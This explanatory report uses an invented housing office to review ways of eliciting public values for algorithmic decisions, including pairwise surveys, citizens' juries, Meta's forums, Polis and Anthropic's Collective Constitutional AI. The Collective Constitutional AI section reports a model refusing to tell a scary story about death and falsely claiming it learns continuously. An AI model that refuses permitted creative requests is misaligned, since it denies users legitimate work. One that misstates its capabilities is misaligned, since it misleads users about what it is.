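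Half of the interviewees also used rules that don't fit a weighted sum. One thought that losing a parent was so terrible for a child that it made no difference whether a patient had one child or two. Some counted years of waiting only once a patient approached the point where dialysis becomes dangerous, and others counted children only if they were young. In the housing example, the weight of 0.6 per child means that a fourth child adds as much as the first, even if nobody thinks it should. Researchers can build more flexible models. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), for instance, simulates decision-makers for whom each additional year of life counts for less than the one before. Such models need more data, and researchers have to think of a rule before they can test for it.

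The most serious omissions occur when choosing which features to show, before anyone answers. Cards that show only children, waiting time and disability leave out the fact that an applicant is hiding a violent partner, but the model will still produce precise weights for those three features. Freedman and colleagues reduced this risk by first asking people which attributes should matter, then building their patients from the three most prominent answers. They still had to make those answers concrete, for example by using skin cancer to represent poor general health. The housing office can draw features from its earlier interviews and workshops, and include a box under each pair where people can write in anything that is missing.

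Adding a feature also has a drawback, because its presence on the card suggests that it ought to count. The interviewee who came round to using working hours might never have done so if the card had not listed them. The wording can also influence people. "Needs a ground-floor flat" and "has a disability" may describe the same applicant but lead to different choices. McElfresh and colleagues cite evidence that the order of the questions and the set of options influence people too. Shuffling the cards, as the kidney researchers did, evens out the effect of position but not of wording. To test the effect of wording, the office could give half of the residents a differently worded version and compare the weights. If the weight for disability falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the office should report both figures and find out what people understood by each phrase.

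### Letting people decline to choose

Most surveys of this kind require an answer to every pair. McElfresh and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They gave 15 kidney decisions to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also flip a coin, and they did so 275 times out of 930. The share of votes for the more popular patient then depended on how the researchers treated the flips:

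Forced to choose: 751 of 900 votes, or 83%

Coin flips left out: 581 of 655 votes, or 89%

Coin flips split equally between the patients: 718.5 of 930 votes, or 77%

If undecided people picked at random when forced to choose, the last figure would match the first. Neither the last figure nor the middle one does, so forcing a choice loses information that no simple adjustment can recover. In this study, the more popular patients stayed well ahead under every method, but in a closer contest, how a method handles undecided people could decide the result.

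People may not want to choose because the two patients seem equally deserving, because each has a strong claim of a different kind, or because they don't want to play God. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) reexamined the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews and found signs of indecision in 18, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. One participant chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," but that answer would look the same in the data as a confident one.

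Letting people say they are undecided is informative when they answer honestly. If a resident says that two applicants are too close to call, the office learns that the resident's scores for them are nearly equal, while a forced choice shows only which is higher. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, allowing people to report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their weights. A real survey would gain less, because some people will probably report indecision to avoid thinking, and the simulated people had no wish to finish early.

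The housing office could offer separate buttons for "too close to call", "I need to know more" and "the office should not decide this way". Without the last button, anyone who objects to ranking people by software has to either help design the system or leave the survey, and the results won't show the objection in either case. The office should count these answers separately and give them to the director before she decides whether to buy the software. It should also be wary of testing the buttons on language models, since the models Dickerson and colleagues tried hardly ever used the coin flip.

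### Choosing between results instead of applicants

Some views about fairness concern all the decisions together, so a choice between two options can't express them. Suppose a resident of the invented city wants 55% of the flats to go to families and 45% to people living alone. When she chooses between a family and a single person with equal needs, she doesn't know who got the other flats, so she leans slightly towards the family. She does the same with every such pair. Software that followed her answers would give every flat to a family, instead of the 55% she wanted. Flanigan and Si prove that this can happen with proportional shares, and that some views about equality can't be detected from pairwise choices, however many questions people answer.

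One way round this is to let people choose between overall results. The office could describe two possible years of lettings, one in which families get 600 of the 900 flats and disabled applicants wait three years on average, and another in which families get 500 and disabled applicants wait two. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tried this for heart transplants in the United States in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. Participants compared two versions of the transplant system on six results, including the years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the transplant rate for patients from poor communities. They could also answer "too close to call".

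After each answer, an algorithm chose the next pair to rule out as many of the remaining possible weights as it could. Participants needed about 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. The researchers then showed each participant ten more random pairs, and the participants' weights correctly predicted 75.8% of their answers. Some of the wrong predictions may be due to participants wavering rather than to faulty weights. Years of life gained received the largest average weight (0.37), followed by survival on the waiting list (0.28). The transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups received about 0.1 each.

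The simple weighted sum did better here than would be expected from the kidney interviews. The researchers gave language models thirteen participants' earlier answers and written explanations of their choices, but none of the models predicted the remaining choices better than the weights did. A sum can evidently predict most choices without describing how people make them, at least when the options are overall results.

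The study had only 26 participants, all from academic communities. The researchers excluded people who did not finish, who on average gave up after about eight questions. People on a waiting list for a heart might well give more weight to their chance of getting one. Zilberstein and colleagues also used the weights to design an allocation policy, which in a simulation achieved 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for the current American policy. But the score was based on the participants' own weights, so the comparison shows that software can pursue a goal once people have set it, but not whether these were the right people to set it.

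Comparing results is also harder, because an applicant can picture a family in one room more easily than a five-percentage-point change in a letting rate. The office could use both kinds of question and check whether the rules residents favour for individual applicants would produce the results they want for the city. If the rules wouldn't, the office should show residents the conflict instead of resolving it for them.

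### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Internet users saw a self-driving car that was about to harm either its passengers or pedestrians, and chose which group should be harmed. The researchers varied who the passengers and pedestrians were and what the car had to do, and reported which features influenced the choices. Other researchers then used the answers to train models that predict the moral judgments of individuals and groups.

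The experiment made it plausible that engineers could ask the public about machine ethics on a large scale, and the kidney studies use much the same format. It also drew criticism. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, "Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?", for the warning that combining everyone's answers can drown out minorities. If 60% of people would rather spare the passengers in every case, a car that follows the majority will always do so, and the other 40% will have no influence.

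Some participants here would probably also have changed their answers if asked again. Boerstler and colleagues report that in an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing a few people to save others, 8–20% of participants reversed their judgment when asked a second time.

The format also excluded other answers. Someone who thought the car should have been driving more slowly, or that it should never consider a person's age, still had to pick a victim. Engineers can act on both objections when they design the car and decide what information it uses, long before any crash. The housing office would lose the same kind of advice if it asked residents only which of two families should go without a flat.

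## Getting considered recommendations through deliberation

A resident who thinks the office should leave medical files alone, or should not buy the software at all, can't say so by choosing between two families. The office has to ask her what it should do and give her the facts and the time to work out an answer.

### Asking what to do about a concern

It helps to start from one concern that came up in the interviews. The invented housing office could put it like this:

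> Some applicants hide a partner's violence from every official, so the software would rank them too low. What should the office do about this, and what should it avoid?

The office could count the answers more easily if it asked whether officers should be able to overrule the ranking, but that question assumes what the remedy should be. If asked the open question instead, a tenant might propose that a women's refuge vouch for applicants, or that the office carry on without software.

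People's first proposals often overlook facts that no one outside the office could have known. Suppose a tenant wants an officer to phone every applicant before the software ranks her. Calling the 6,000 waiting households for 15 minutes each would take 1,500 hours, roughly a year's work for one officer. After learning this, the tenant might still want the calls, or limit them to families with children. Then an applicant points out that a violent partner may be listening to the call. A ten-minute survey doesn't allow this exchange. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, sees a similar limit in polls about AI regulation, which give only broad indications of how the public may judge a proposal.

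### Juries, assemblies and polls

A *citizens' jury* is a small group that meets for several days to answer a set question. *Debating Data*, from the Oxford research centre WEH, puts the usual size at 12 to 24 people. A *citizens' assembly* works similarly, with more people and more time. A *deliberative poll* surveys the same people twice, before and after they discuss the subject. James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed it in the late 1980s, according to Democracy Technologies.

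| | Citizens' jury | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 12–24 people, balanced to mirror the population | About 100 or more, usually by sortition | Several hundred, ideally with a control group that only answers the surveys |
| Briefing | Talks on the first day or two | Talks and reading over several weekends | Written and video material with arguments on each side |
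| Witnesses | Jurors question experts and affected people | Members do the same, often in topic groups | A panel answers questions from the small groups |
| Small groups | List reasons for and against | Work through one topic each | Discuss proposals that the organisers wrote |
| Drafting | Jurors write a report | Members write recommendations | None |
| Vote | On the set questions or the report | On each recommendation | Each person repeats the survey alone |
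| Sponsor's reply | To the report | To each recommendation | To the survey results |
| Usual length | 2–5 days | Several weekends | One weekend |
| Participants' pay | £9,450 | £126,000 | £84,000 |

The last row is a rough calculation for a jury of 18 over five days, an assembly of 100 over twelve days and a poll of 400 over two. It uses a rate of £105 a day per person, based on two British juries studied in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), where jurors received £525 for five days, including expenses. Facilitators, rooms and the staff who prepare the briefing cost extra, though an online poll saves on rooms.

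For the housing office, a jury would be enough to work out what to do about hidden violence. A poll makes more sense if the council wants to know how informed residents would split over a list of finished options. An assembly could review the city's whole housing policy, but it would be an expensive way to settle a few rules for one piece of software.

### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had to write guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. Together with a patient safety research centre in Manchester, it commissioned juries in Coventry and Manchester in February 2019. The jurors considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate.

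The organisers chose 18 people for each jury from 451 applicants. They matched the jurors to England's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and tried to match them to the results of a national survey on how comfortable people were with automated decisions. The Jefferson Center, which ran the sessions, calls this random selection, but 32 of the 36 jurors had come through a job website.

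For two days the jurors heard four experts. One explained the trade-off, one explained the law, one argued for accuracy and one argued for explanations. Over the next two days they worked through four scenarios. For each, they watched an interview with someone from the field, questioned a computer scientist, listed advantages and disadvantages in small groups, and voted anonymously for one of three systems. On the last day they answered general questions. ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report on the work, gives the accuracy of each system, and van der Veer and colleagues give the votes:

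| Scenario | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the health scenarios, jurors wanted a fast, correct decision and thought explanations could come later. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order of the balls. But a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could use one to challenge a biased decision. Only one juror thought an AI decision needed explaining when a human would not normally explain it.

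We can't tell how many jurors changed their minds, because they did not vote on the scenarios beforehand. When they applied, 23 of the 36 were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as accuracy improves, but that was a different question. Some of them may have preferred accuracy in medicine from the start. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey experiment that offered a similar trade-off to people who had read only short definitions, and, as its title suggests, the result was much the same. A sponsor who only wants to know which option is more popular may not need five days of deliberation. The juries' advantage was that jurors said when and why an explanation mattered to them.

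The ICO used the jurors' results in its guidance after discussing them with practitioners at three roundtables. Most practitioners considered the jurors' demands modest and achievable, and participants also stressed that the right explanation depends on the context. According to the ICO, "Consider context" then became one of the four principles in the draft guidance. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute (2020) published a final version in May 2020. Despite the health votes, the ICO suggested in its interim report that patients might still want other information, such as how someone had checked that the system was safe.

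### The Health Foundation's workshops

Seven years later, another British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), wanted to know what the public thought about AI in health care. It had set up a National Commission on how to regulate the technology. The Health Foundation, a charity, became the commission's research partner, according to a summary that TRFT Library and Knowledge Service (2026) republished. The Health Foundation's *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combines national polling with a deliberative exercise.

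The research company Ipsos ran the exercise in March and April 2026, with 78 people in three workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, partly online. Ipsos's *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for AI* (2026) reports that accuracy was again the highest priority. Participants generally expected a tool to at least match an unrushed clinician in the same field working under real conditions. They put safety before speed, wanted stricter rules for diagnosis than for paperwork, and wanted regulators to monitor systems after launch and step in if problems emerged. Ipsos's summary describes these final views but gives no figures for how they changed.

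The participants' demand for accuracy is precise enough to test, but their demand for human oversight, which they considered especially important for diagnosis, is harder to turn into a rule. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), by ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, warns that a person may remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already made. The 2019 jurors mostly accepted a stroke diagnosis without any explanation, but a doctor overseeing such a diagnosis might have to repeat much of the work to check it. The organisers could have used a further session to ask people whether they would give up accuracy or oversight if they couldn't have both.

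The commission published its report on 10 September 2026, the same day as the foundation's findings. According to ai@cam, the report emphasises responsibility for AI throughout a system's life and across the health service. This fits what participants said about monitoring, but an expert commission could well have reached the same conclusion without them.

### Meta's community forums

Meta had more people deliberate and measured how their opinions changed. *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (Meta, June 2023) announced a forum whose principles "could then help inform our systems". In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online over a weekend. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed. Participants received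 arguments for and against 38 proposals about chatbots, discussed them in small video groups, and questioned experts. They answered the same survey before and after, as did a control group of 1,108 people who did not deliberate.

Some opinions changed a lot. Before the event, 34% of the Americans wanted a chatbot to remind users in every reply that it was a bot, but afterwards only 19% did. Support in Spain for humanlike chatbots rose from 38% to 54%. Opposition to chatbots using people's past conversations without telling them rose by 11 to 16 percentage points in all four countries. Other opinions hardly changed. Both before and after the event, about 78% of the Germans wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship and avoid romance.

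People might also change their answers because of the news, or because they are taking the survey a second time. The researchers therefore subtracted the change in the control group from the change among participants, a method called *difference in differences*. In Brazil, participants' average support for the undisclosed use of past conversations fell by 1.06 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the control group's rose by about 0.09:

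−1.06 − 0.09 = −1.15

This difference was statistically significant. In total, seven differences were significant in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain, out of about 36 proposals per country. About two per country would be expected by chance. So the forum probably changed some opinions, though the researchers found no clear effect on most proposals.

Even with a control group, the participants may have been unusually interested in the subject, because only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. Chang and colleagues claim that the results apply to each country's general population. That claim is too strong, because the participants came from panels of volunteers, and only a third of the people interviewed had expressed interest in the event.

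It is less clear what Meta did with the results. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) states that its teams "have been reviewing these findings". Another forum followed in October 2024, with 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, published by the Stanford lab, says that Meta would publish more about how it acted on results, and that the lab would call past participants to tell them about Meta's response. Meta also says that it uses the findings in product and policy decisions and that this can take time. Under these promises, Meta could still ignore a proposal without giving a reason. In an article carried by the Living Library, an outsider who was able to observe the process from within was excited by it as a proof of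 concept, but thought participants would need more power, and the process more openness, for it to be truly democratic.

### Briefings and questions that settle the answer

Participants learn most of what they know about the subject from material the organisers chose. In the British juries, the witnesses for the health scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other two scenarios, jurors heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the comparison. The ICO adds that the briefing may have overemphasised accuracy and left out how the systems would cope with unusual conditions.

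An independent panel of three checked all the jury's materials for bias, each side had an advocate, and the researchers published what the jurors saw. Meta had an advisory committee vet its briefing, and some of the results were inconvenient for the company, such as participants' opposition to using past conversations. But the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose in every country, by 4 to 9 points. They may have learned something reassuring, or the briefing may have been too favourable to AI. To reduce that risk, the housing office could let a tenants' group that opposes the software choose one of the witnesses and comment on the briefing before anyone else reads it.

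A narrow question can mislead a jury as much as a slanted briefing. Some of the practitioners at the ICO's roundtables argued that jurors had faced a false choice between accuracy and explanation, because even highly accurate systems can be explained. Van der Veer and colleagues agree that a simple model sometimes performs as well as a complex one. The ICO argues that a clear choice shows how much people value an explanation. That is a good reason to pose such a choice in research, but an office about to buy software also needs to ask whether a supplier can offer both accuracy and explanation.

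The ICO also worried that the wording led jurors to think of the majority who get a correct decision. Among 1,000 stroke patients, the most accurate system would make 50 mistakes and the fully explained one 250, so 31 jurors understandably chose the most accurate. They might have hesitated if they had imagined being one of the 50, with no explanation to show where the diagnosis went wrong. Before the vote, the housing office should describe what it's like to get a correct decision and a wrong one.

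### Recommendations that someone can carry out

On the last day, the British jurors suggested ways to build confidence in AI decisions, and 40% of their suggestions were about education or public awareness. Jurors generally did not specify who should provide it, but when they did, they most often named the government. The ICO could only promise to consider how its guidance and other work might help.

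A facilitator can prevent much of this during drafting by asking who should do what, by when and why. (Some organisers have a language model write the first draft of a group's statement, which needs checks of its own.) In the invented city, jurors might start with "The office should protect victims of violence" and end with this:

> Victims often hide violence from the office, so from October two officers together may move an applicant up the list if a doctor, school or refuge reports danger at home. Every six months, the director publishes how often they did so. The vote was 17 for and 3 against.

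The director can then accept all, part or none of the recommendation, and publish her reason. If jurors want more flats, the facilitator should tell them that the director can't provide any, and help them address the recommendation to the council. The jurors should decide whether to keep that recommendation, because a sponsor that deletes everything outside its powers may remove what participants consider most important.

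The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped organise Meta's forum, says more confidently that such forums produce "concrete and actionable recommendations". However, participants in the forum on chatbots were rating existing proposals, so the results were likely to be concrete. Citizens who write their own proposals need more help and time, but they can suggest things the organisers never thought of.

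### Group pressure and small numbers

People who spend five days together may agree because they like each other or are tired of arguing. Anonymous voting, which the British juries used, helps. Running two separate juries also gives some idea of how much the result depends on the group. Coventry and Manchester reached similar results in three scenarios. On job applications, however, 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle option, while Manchester's split evenly, six for each system. If both cities held the same views and jurors voted independently, a gap this wide in support for the middle option would appear only about 2% of the time. This is only weak evidence of group influence, because there were four scenarios to compare and the cities may simply have differed. Still, a sponsor who had held only the Coventry jury would have been far too confident about recruitment.

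Meta's organisers managed discussions with software that kept a queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was uncivil. This works better for restraining people who talk too much than for helping someone who stays silent because she expects the others to disapprove.

Even without group pressure, 36 jurors are too few to measure public opinion. If they had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 16 percentage points. The majorities for accuracy in the health scenarios are far larger than that, but the 20 votes out of 36 for the middle option on recruitment don't establish that most of the public would choose it. Defenders of juries can reply that juries are meant to show what people conclude, and why, once they are well informed. That is reasonable as long as the sponsor doesn't report the result as "56% of the public". The housing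 office could have a jury draft the options, then survey several hundred applicants about them, giving a short version of the arguments on each side.

### Minority reports and advice to stop

If 17 jurors support a rule and three oppose it, the three may have noticed something important. They should write their own reasons, with a facilitator's help if they want it, and the office should print them next to the recommendation instead of in an appendix. A good minority report includes the number of people who signed it, what they would do instead and what evidence might change their minds. Three applicants might object, for example, that doctors charge for letters, so the rule would help only people who can pay. Signers shouldn't have to give their names, and the majority shouldn't edit the text.

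Someone who opposes the whole system needs a way to vote against it. In the British juries' rehabilitation scenario, a juror from Manchester doubted that AI could judge anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend. All 36 jurors still chose one of the three AI systems, so the totals don't show this objection.

The housing office should therefore hold two votes. Jurors first vote on whether the office should buy the software. Then all of them, including those who voted no, vote on which rules should apply if the office buys it anyway. Suppose 12 of 20 jurors advise against buying, and 17 support the rule about danger at home. If the office published only the 17 votes for the rule, readers would think the jury had approved the software. The office should put the advice not to buy at the top of the report, with the reasons, and answer it separately. Amsterdam's published account of Smart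 Check contains no such answer. In the invented city, a majority against buying would also trigger the public council debate that the director promised.

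## Collecting and voting on proposals from large numbers of people

A jury has about 20 members, but the invented housing office has 6,000 households on its waiting list, and any of them may have noticed a fault or thought of a remedy that the jurors missed. If the office invited suggestions on its website, someone would have to read thousands of them and guess which ones other applicants support. A *wiki survey* gives part of this work to the participants, who write proposals and vote on each other's.

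### How Polis works

The best-known wiki survey is Polis, free software that dates from 2012 and gained wider attention after Taiwan's Sunflower Movement used it in 2014 and 2015. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed the voting records of 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 332 participants, and the largest, which the German political movement Aufstehen held in 2018, had more than 33,000.

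The organiser first writes some *seed statements*, 23 in the median conversation. In the invented city these might include "Years of waiting should count for more than illness" and "The office should not read medical files". A participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. She can also add a statement of up to 140 characters, such as "If a women's refuge says someone is in danger, believe it." Other people can vote on her statement, but nobody can reply to it.

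Under strict moderation, a new statement stays hidden until the organiser approves it. Under permissive moderation, it appears at once and the organiser can remove it later. Among the conversations whose moderation setting Gelauff could determine, about half used strict moderation. Participants don't learn whether the organiser accepted their statement.

Most conversations that keep admitting statements soon have more than anyone will read. In these, the median participant voted on only about 15% of the statements available. The software therefore has to choose what to show, and it favours statements that are new, that separate the opinion groups or that many people have agreed with. Gelauff used the source code to calculate how strong this last preference is. Polis adds 1 to a statement's agreements and 2 to its votes, so that the first few votes don't count for too much, and later squares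 the result. After ten votes, a statement with ten agreements therefore has far more priority than one with none, if they are otherwise alike:

(11/12) ÷ (1/12) = 11

11² = 121

An unpopular warning can therefore be shown to almost no one else after ten people have seen it. Between March 2025 and July 2026, an error in the code gave all statements roughly equal priority, so the same statement may have had quite different chances of being shown in two conversations a year apart.

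The median participant spent about four minutes voting, and fewer than one in ten are known to have come back. People heard no evidence and met nobody who disagreed with them, so Polis is better at gathering proposals than at testing them. Some organisers therefore combine it with meetings. Austria's climate assembly of 2022 ran five Polis conversations, with more than 5,000 participants, alongside its six weekends of meetings. In Taiwan, 104 people voted on statements about AI regulation in December 2024, and according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), the results guided a workshop for 44 people three days later.

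Polis also identifies people by a browser cookie, so someone who deletes the cookie can vote again. If the housing office wants to report how many applicants agree, it should send each household its own code.

### How the software finds opinion groups

Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then sorts people into groups in four steps:

1. It ignores rejected statements and, except in very small conversations, people who have cast fewer than seven votes without answering everything on offer.
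2. It places everyone on a flat map, with people who voted alike close together. The method, *principal component analysis*, finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most. If applicants who want waiting time to count also tend to oppose reading medical files, one direction can capture both opinions.
3. It divides the map into groups by *k-means clustering*. The software picks a centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
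4. It tries from two to five groups and picks the number that separates people most clearly, with some smoothing so that the number doesn't jump about as votes arrive.

The groups therefore reflect how people voted and may not match differences in age, income or need. Women who hide a partner's violence may be spread across all the groups. To find out how applicants voted, the office can include a statement such as "I am on the waiting list" and compare the votes of people who agree with it to everyone else's.

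The software also never looks for a single group, so it will usually split even a crowd that agrees on almost everything into two. A report that "two camps emerged" is therefore no evidence that the public is divided. Of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had the reported number of groups, 85 had two. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. The results differ because Polis keeps updating its groups from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes and moderation decisions arrived. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated groups are better, and advises organisers to do their own analysis once voting has closed.

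That advice matters most for conversations with few participants. The Taiwanese vote on AI regulation sorted 104 people into five groups, about 21 people each, so changing a few votes might have changed the groups.

### Agreement across groups

If the office simply ranked statements by total support, a large group could outvote a small one every time. Polis offers a different score, *group-aware consensus*. For each statement, it estimates the probability that a random member of each group will agree, then multiplies these probabilities:

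group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B) × …

Suppose group A makes up 70% of the voters in the invented city and group B makes up 30%. The statement "Years of waiting should count most" gets 95% agreement in A and 60% in B. The statement "Every applicant should learn the reasons for her place" gets 86% in both groups.

| | Total support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|
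| Years of waiting | 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 84.5% | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 |
| Reasons for her place | 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.86 = 86% | 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74 |

The two statements have almost the same total support but very different scores, because 40% of group B did not agree with the first. The formula doesn't include group sizes, so the first statement would still score 0.57 if B were only 3% of the voters. This protects small groups, but it also gives a few people with unusual votes great power if the software puts them in their own group.

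Every additional group lowers the score, unless all its members agree. If the software splits group B in two and 86% of each half agrees with the second statement, the statement's score falls from 0.74 to 0.64 (0.86³), even though nobody has changed a vote. With five groups at 86% each, it would be 0.47 (0.86⁵). Scores are therefore comparable only within one conversation and one set of groups, so an office can't rely on a cut-off from another project. It could instead take the square root of the score for two groups, the cube root for three and so on, which gives 0.86 in each of these cases.

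The score also lets a small group block a proposal without helping that group get one adopted, and taking a root doesn't fix this limitation. If 95% of group B wants the office to trust letters from refuges, while 40% of group A agrees and the other 60% passes, the statement scores only 0.38. The score treats a pass the same as a disagreement, although the people who passed may just not know what a refuge does.

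The office could choose a set of statements in which everybody finds something they support, instead of choosing statements that everybody likes. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, calls such a set a representative "slate". If ten statements go to the director, a fair slate might include about three that matter mostly to group B. Grossi points out that this approach has stayed almost entirely within academic work, and that very little research has examined which algorithms such platforms should use. Gelauff cites one 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social choice method than by one from Polis.

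### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) believe the resulting model, described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, is the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. Anthropic already had a training method, Constitutional AI, in which a model picks which of two responses better fits a written principle. The list of principles is called the "constitution", and Anthropic's employees had written the existing one.

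A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The paper's average of 34 votes per person is actually the average per statement.) After moderation, 275 statements remained. Polis found two opinion groups, and the median statement had a group-aware consensus of 0.70.

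To decide which public statements to include, the organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas. They matched the number so that the two constitutions would be about equally dense, which made the training less risky. The resulting cut-off score, 0.723, was not chosen as a natural boundary between agreement and disagreement. After merging similar statements, they had a public constitution of 75 principles.

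The paper's picture of the two opinion groups shows 708 people in one and 386 in the other, a total of 1,094, which is 92 more than the reported number of participants. According to a caption in Anthropic's blog post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the picture shows the raw data from before the organisers removed invalid participants and comments, so the 92 were presumably among the people removed.

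### What the organisers decided

Anthropic published a long list of the judgment calls behind the project, which few organisers do. These probably mattered most:

| Decision | What the organisers did | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to invite | Took only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family | Left out people who don't follow AI but may still feel its effects |
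| How to begin | Wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution | Brought some of the company's ideas into the public's list |
| Who may propose | Required 30 votes before anyone could add a statement | Reduced duplicates, but also proposals from people who gave up early |
| What to remove | Rejected duplicates, nonsense, insults and ideas the training method couldn't use | Cut the list by about three-quarters |
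| How many to keep | Matched the 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution | Excluded more than half of the remaining statements |
| How to merge | Combined similar statements | Gave an idea the same weight whether one person or ten had proposed it |
| How to word the rules | Turned each statement into an instruction to choose between responses | Changed the meaning of some |

The organisers had a good reason to screen participants. In pilots without screening, they got confused and irrelevant statements, even after trying to explain the subject. They assumed screening would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT have not read an article about AI and talked about it at home. The sample may have matched the population in age and income but not in interest in technology.

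Huang and colleagues also think the seeds probably made no material difference, since participants added so many other statements. The published lists suggest that they did matter, because at least nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the public constitution in nearly the same words, including the rules against threats, torture and harm to users. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution, so some of the 50% overlap the organisers found between the two constitutions was due to the seeds. Participants did vote for these statements, and might have written similar ones themselves. Even so, the organisers should have reported the overlap with and without the seeds.

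Moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can only help a model choose between responses, and the model could not report anything. They also removed a proposal to bar people with a criminal record from using AI. Such statements were useless for training, but they were still answers to the question of what the AI should do. The housing office could pass such proposals to whoever can act on them, as it would with a jury's call for more flats.

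### How the trained model behaved

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. Huang and colleagues then compared them. In the last two rows of the table, people talked to two models at once and chose the better response. The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, which rest on the same logistic model as the weights for housing applicants. Higher scores are better in every row:

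| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The paper calls the gap in harmlessness barely significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant difference. The gap is small in either case. On the usual Elo scale, 22 points means that the model trained on Anthropic's constitution would win about 53% of comparisons.

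The public model had lower bias scores on all nine traits in a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The difference was largest for disability and physical appearance. This may be partly because the public constitution has a principle about people with disabilities, which Anthropic's lacked. But the comparison shows the effect of different principles, not of public involvement, since the same 75 principles would have produced the same model if Anthropic's employees had written them.

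The effects of the public constitution are clearer in individual answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained that it wasn't, while the other model declined to give a view. But the public model also refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because of the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". Whoever proposed this principle may have wanted an AI that doesn't frighten people, not one that refuses to tell scary stories. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was continuously learning and improving, in line with a principle about learning from mistakes. The other model correctly answered that it didn't learn from its conversations.

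Participants couldn't have foreseen these results, because they voted on short general statements without seeing what a model would do with them. Huang and colleagues recommend showing participants examples of a model's behaviour in future studies. The researchers also had no direct test of whether the model followed its constitution, and they trained both models on prompts collected before the public constitution existed. Anthropic says using those prompts was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may have had little to do with them.

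### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI first took part in an exercise of this kind in June 2023, as what the Collective Intelligence Project called a "committed audience". It promised to attend a roundtable and to consider and respond to the results, but did not promise to adopt them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes the exercise, in which 1,000 Americans used All Our Ideas, another wiki survey, to rank statements about what would make AI safe for the public and to add their own. The top statement was about not relying too much on AI that even researchers don't fully understand. Participants cared more about good governance than about any single risk, and ranked worries about excessive regulation lowest. Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI.

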